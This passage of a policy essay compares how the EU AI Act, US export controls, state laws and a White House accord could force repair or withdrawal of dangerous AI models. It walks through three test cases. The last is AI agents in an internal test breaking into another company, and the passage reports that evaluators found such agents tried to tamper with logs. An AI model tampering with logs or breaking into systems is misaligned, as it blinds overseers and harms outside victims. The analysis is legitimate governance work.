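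Kessler sees less need for rules. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process the president set up in June. Companies can't prepare for a standard that nobody has written down, though Kessler may be right that a vague threat makes them cooperate. The White House asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected only to this becoming the long-term default.

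An order can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Within days, more than 40 security experts had signed an open letter arguing that the restrictions harmed defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Moussouris recalls that a 2013 international agreement on exporting "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it covered ordinary work on reporting vulnerabilities. The best reply is that an order can be narrower. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, but it could tell approved organisations from everybody else. The government restored Mythos for approved organisations on 26 June, and it could have included that exception in the original order.

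Thierer objects that government would be too slow to stop an intrusion. That is true of an attack that nobody has noticed, but a hosted model can go offline quickly once an official decides. Anthropic turned two models off within hours of the letter.

### Auditors and the White House accord

An order to restrict or withdraw a model depends on good testing, and most of the people able to test these models work for the developers. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September promises an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but can't require a repair.

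In the EU, outside testing is a legal duty for very capable models, according to Virkkunen. The AI Office can also bring in independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This arrangement is stronger because an evaluator who works for the regulator doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get the next job. A panel of scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the office and can alert it to a dangerous model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an advisory forum with commercial and non-commercial members held only its second meeting in November. None of these bodies can issue orders.

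The United States has CAISI, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. It would be awkward for CAISI to report that the order's basis was weak, or that a fix the department had accepted did not work. Publishing its results would do much to solve this problem, and companies could still ask it to leave out the prompts.

### Three test cases

In the first case below, a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a hosted model, and nobody has used it yet. In another, people discover months after an open-weight model's release that it is very good at cyberattacks. In the last, agents in a developer's internal test break into another company without injuring anyone, and the model they run on was never for sale.

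| Rule | Unused jailbreak in a hosted model | Dangerous open-weight model | Break-in during an internal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Investigation; can require a mitigation | Investigation; can stop supply, but not disable copies | Investigation possible; the Act's reach is in dispute |
| California and New York laws | Nothing | Notice, if somebody is badly hurt | Probably nothing; possibly notice |
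| US export controls | Restriction; repair by negotiation | Perhaps a block before release; probably nothing later | Could keep foreign staff away from the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Nothing before harm | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Senate draft | Unclear once the model is out | Perhaps a block before release | Apparently nothing |
| White House accord | Perhaps an audit | Perhaps an audit before release | Perhaps an audit |

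No law in the table requires the developer to report the jailbreak, because nothing that counts as an incident has happened yet. Someone would have to tell the authorities, as Amazon did with its report in June. The EU would then be best placed to get the flaw repaired, because the Commission could evaluate the model, require a mitigation, and fine the company if it refused. The Commission couldn't require a complete fix, since there may not be one, but it could insist on stricter filters or identity checks, or on withdrawal if those failed.

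The AI Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, but not from the duties on the most capable models. The Commission could therefore make the developer of one of those models stop offering it in Europe, but anyone who already had it could keep using it. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for American export controls, so the Commerce Department might be able to stop a US company from publishing them. But the Harvard essay notes that the rules exempt software already in wide circulation. That exemption would probably apply once people everywhere had downloaded the weights.

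The rules fit an **internal test** worst, and that case is close to what happened in July. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The Senate draft covers releases, and an internal model hasn't been released. An export order could bar a developer's foreign employees from the model, but their American colleagues could keep running the test. Rozenshtein adds that such an order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. California might be entitled to a report, because METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs. But the state would have to show that this was deception and that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

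The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't apply here. A Commission official disagrees, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to the test itself but that they do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. The argument is easier to make about a model that the company already sells than about a prototype it never meant to release. If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will have good reason to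 contest whether the Act applies, and the answer will decide whether any regulator in the table can demand a repair after an incident like July's.
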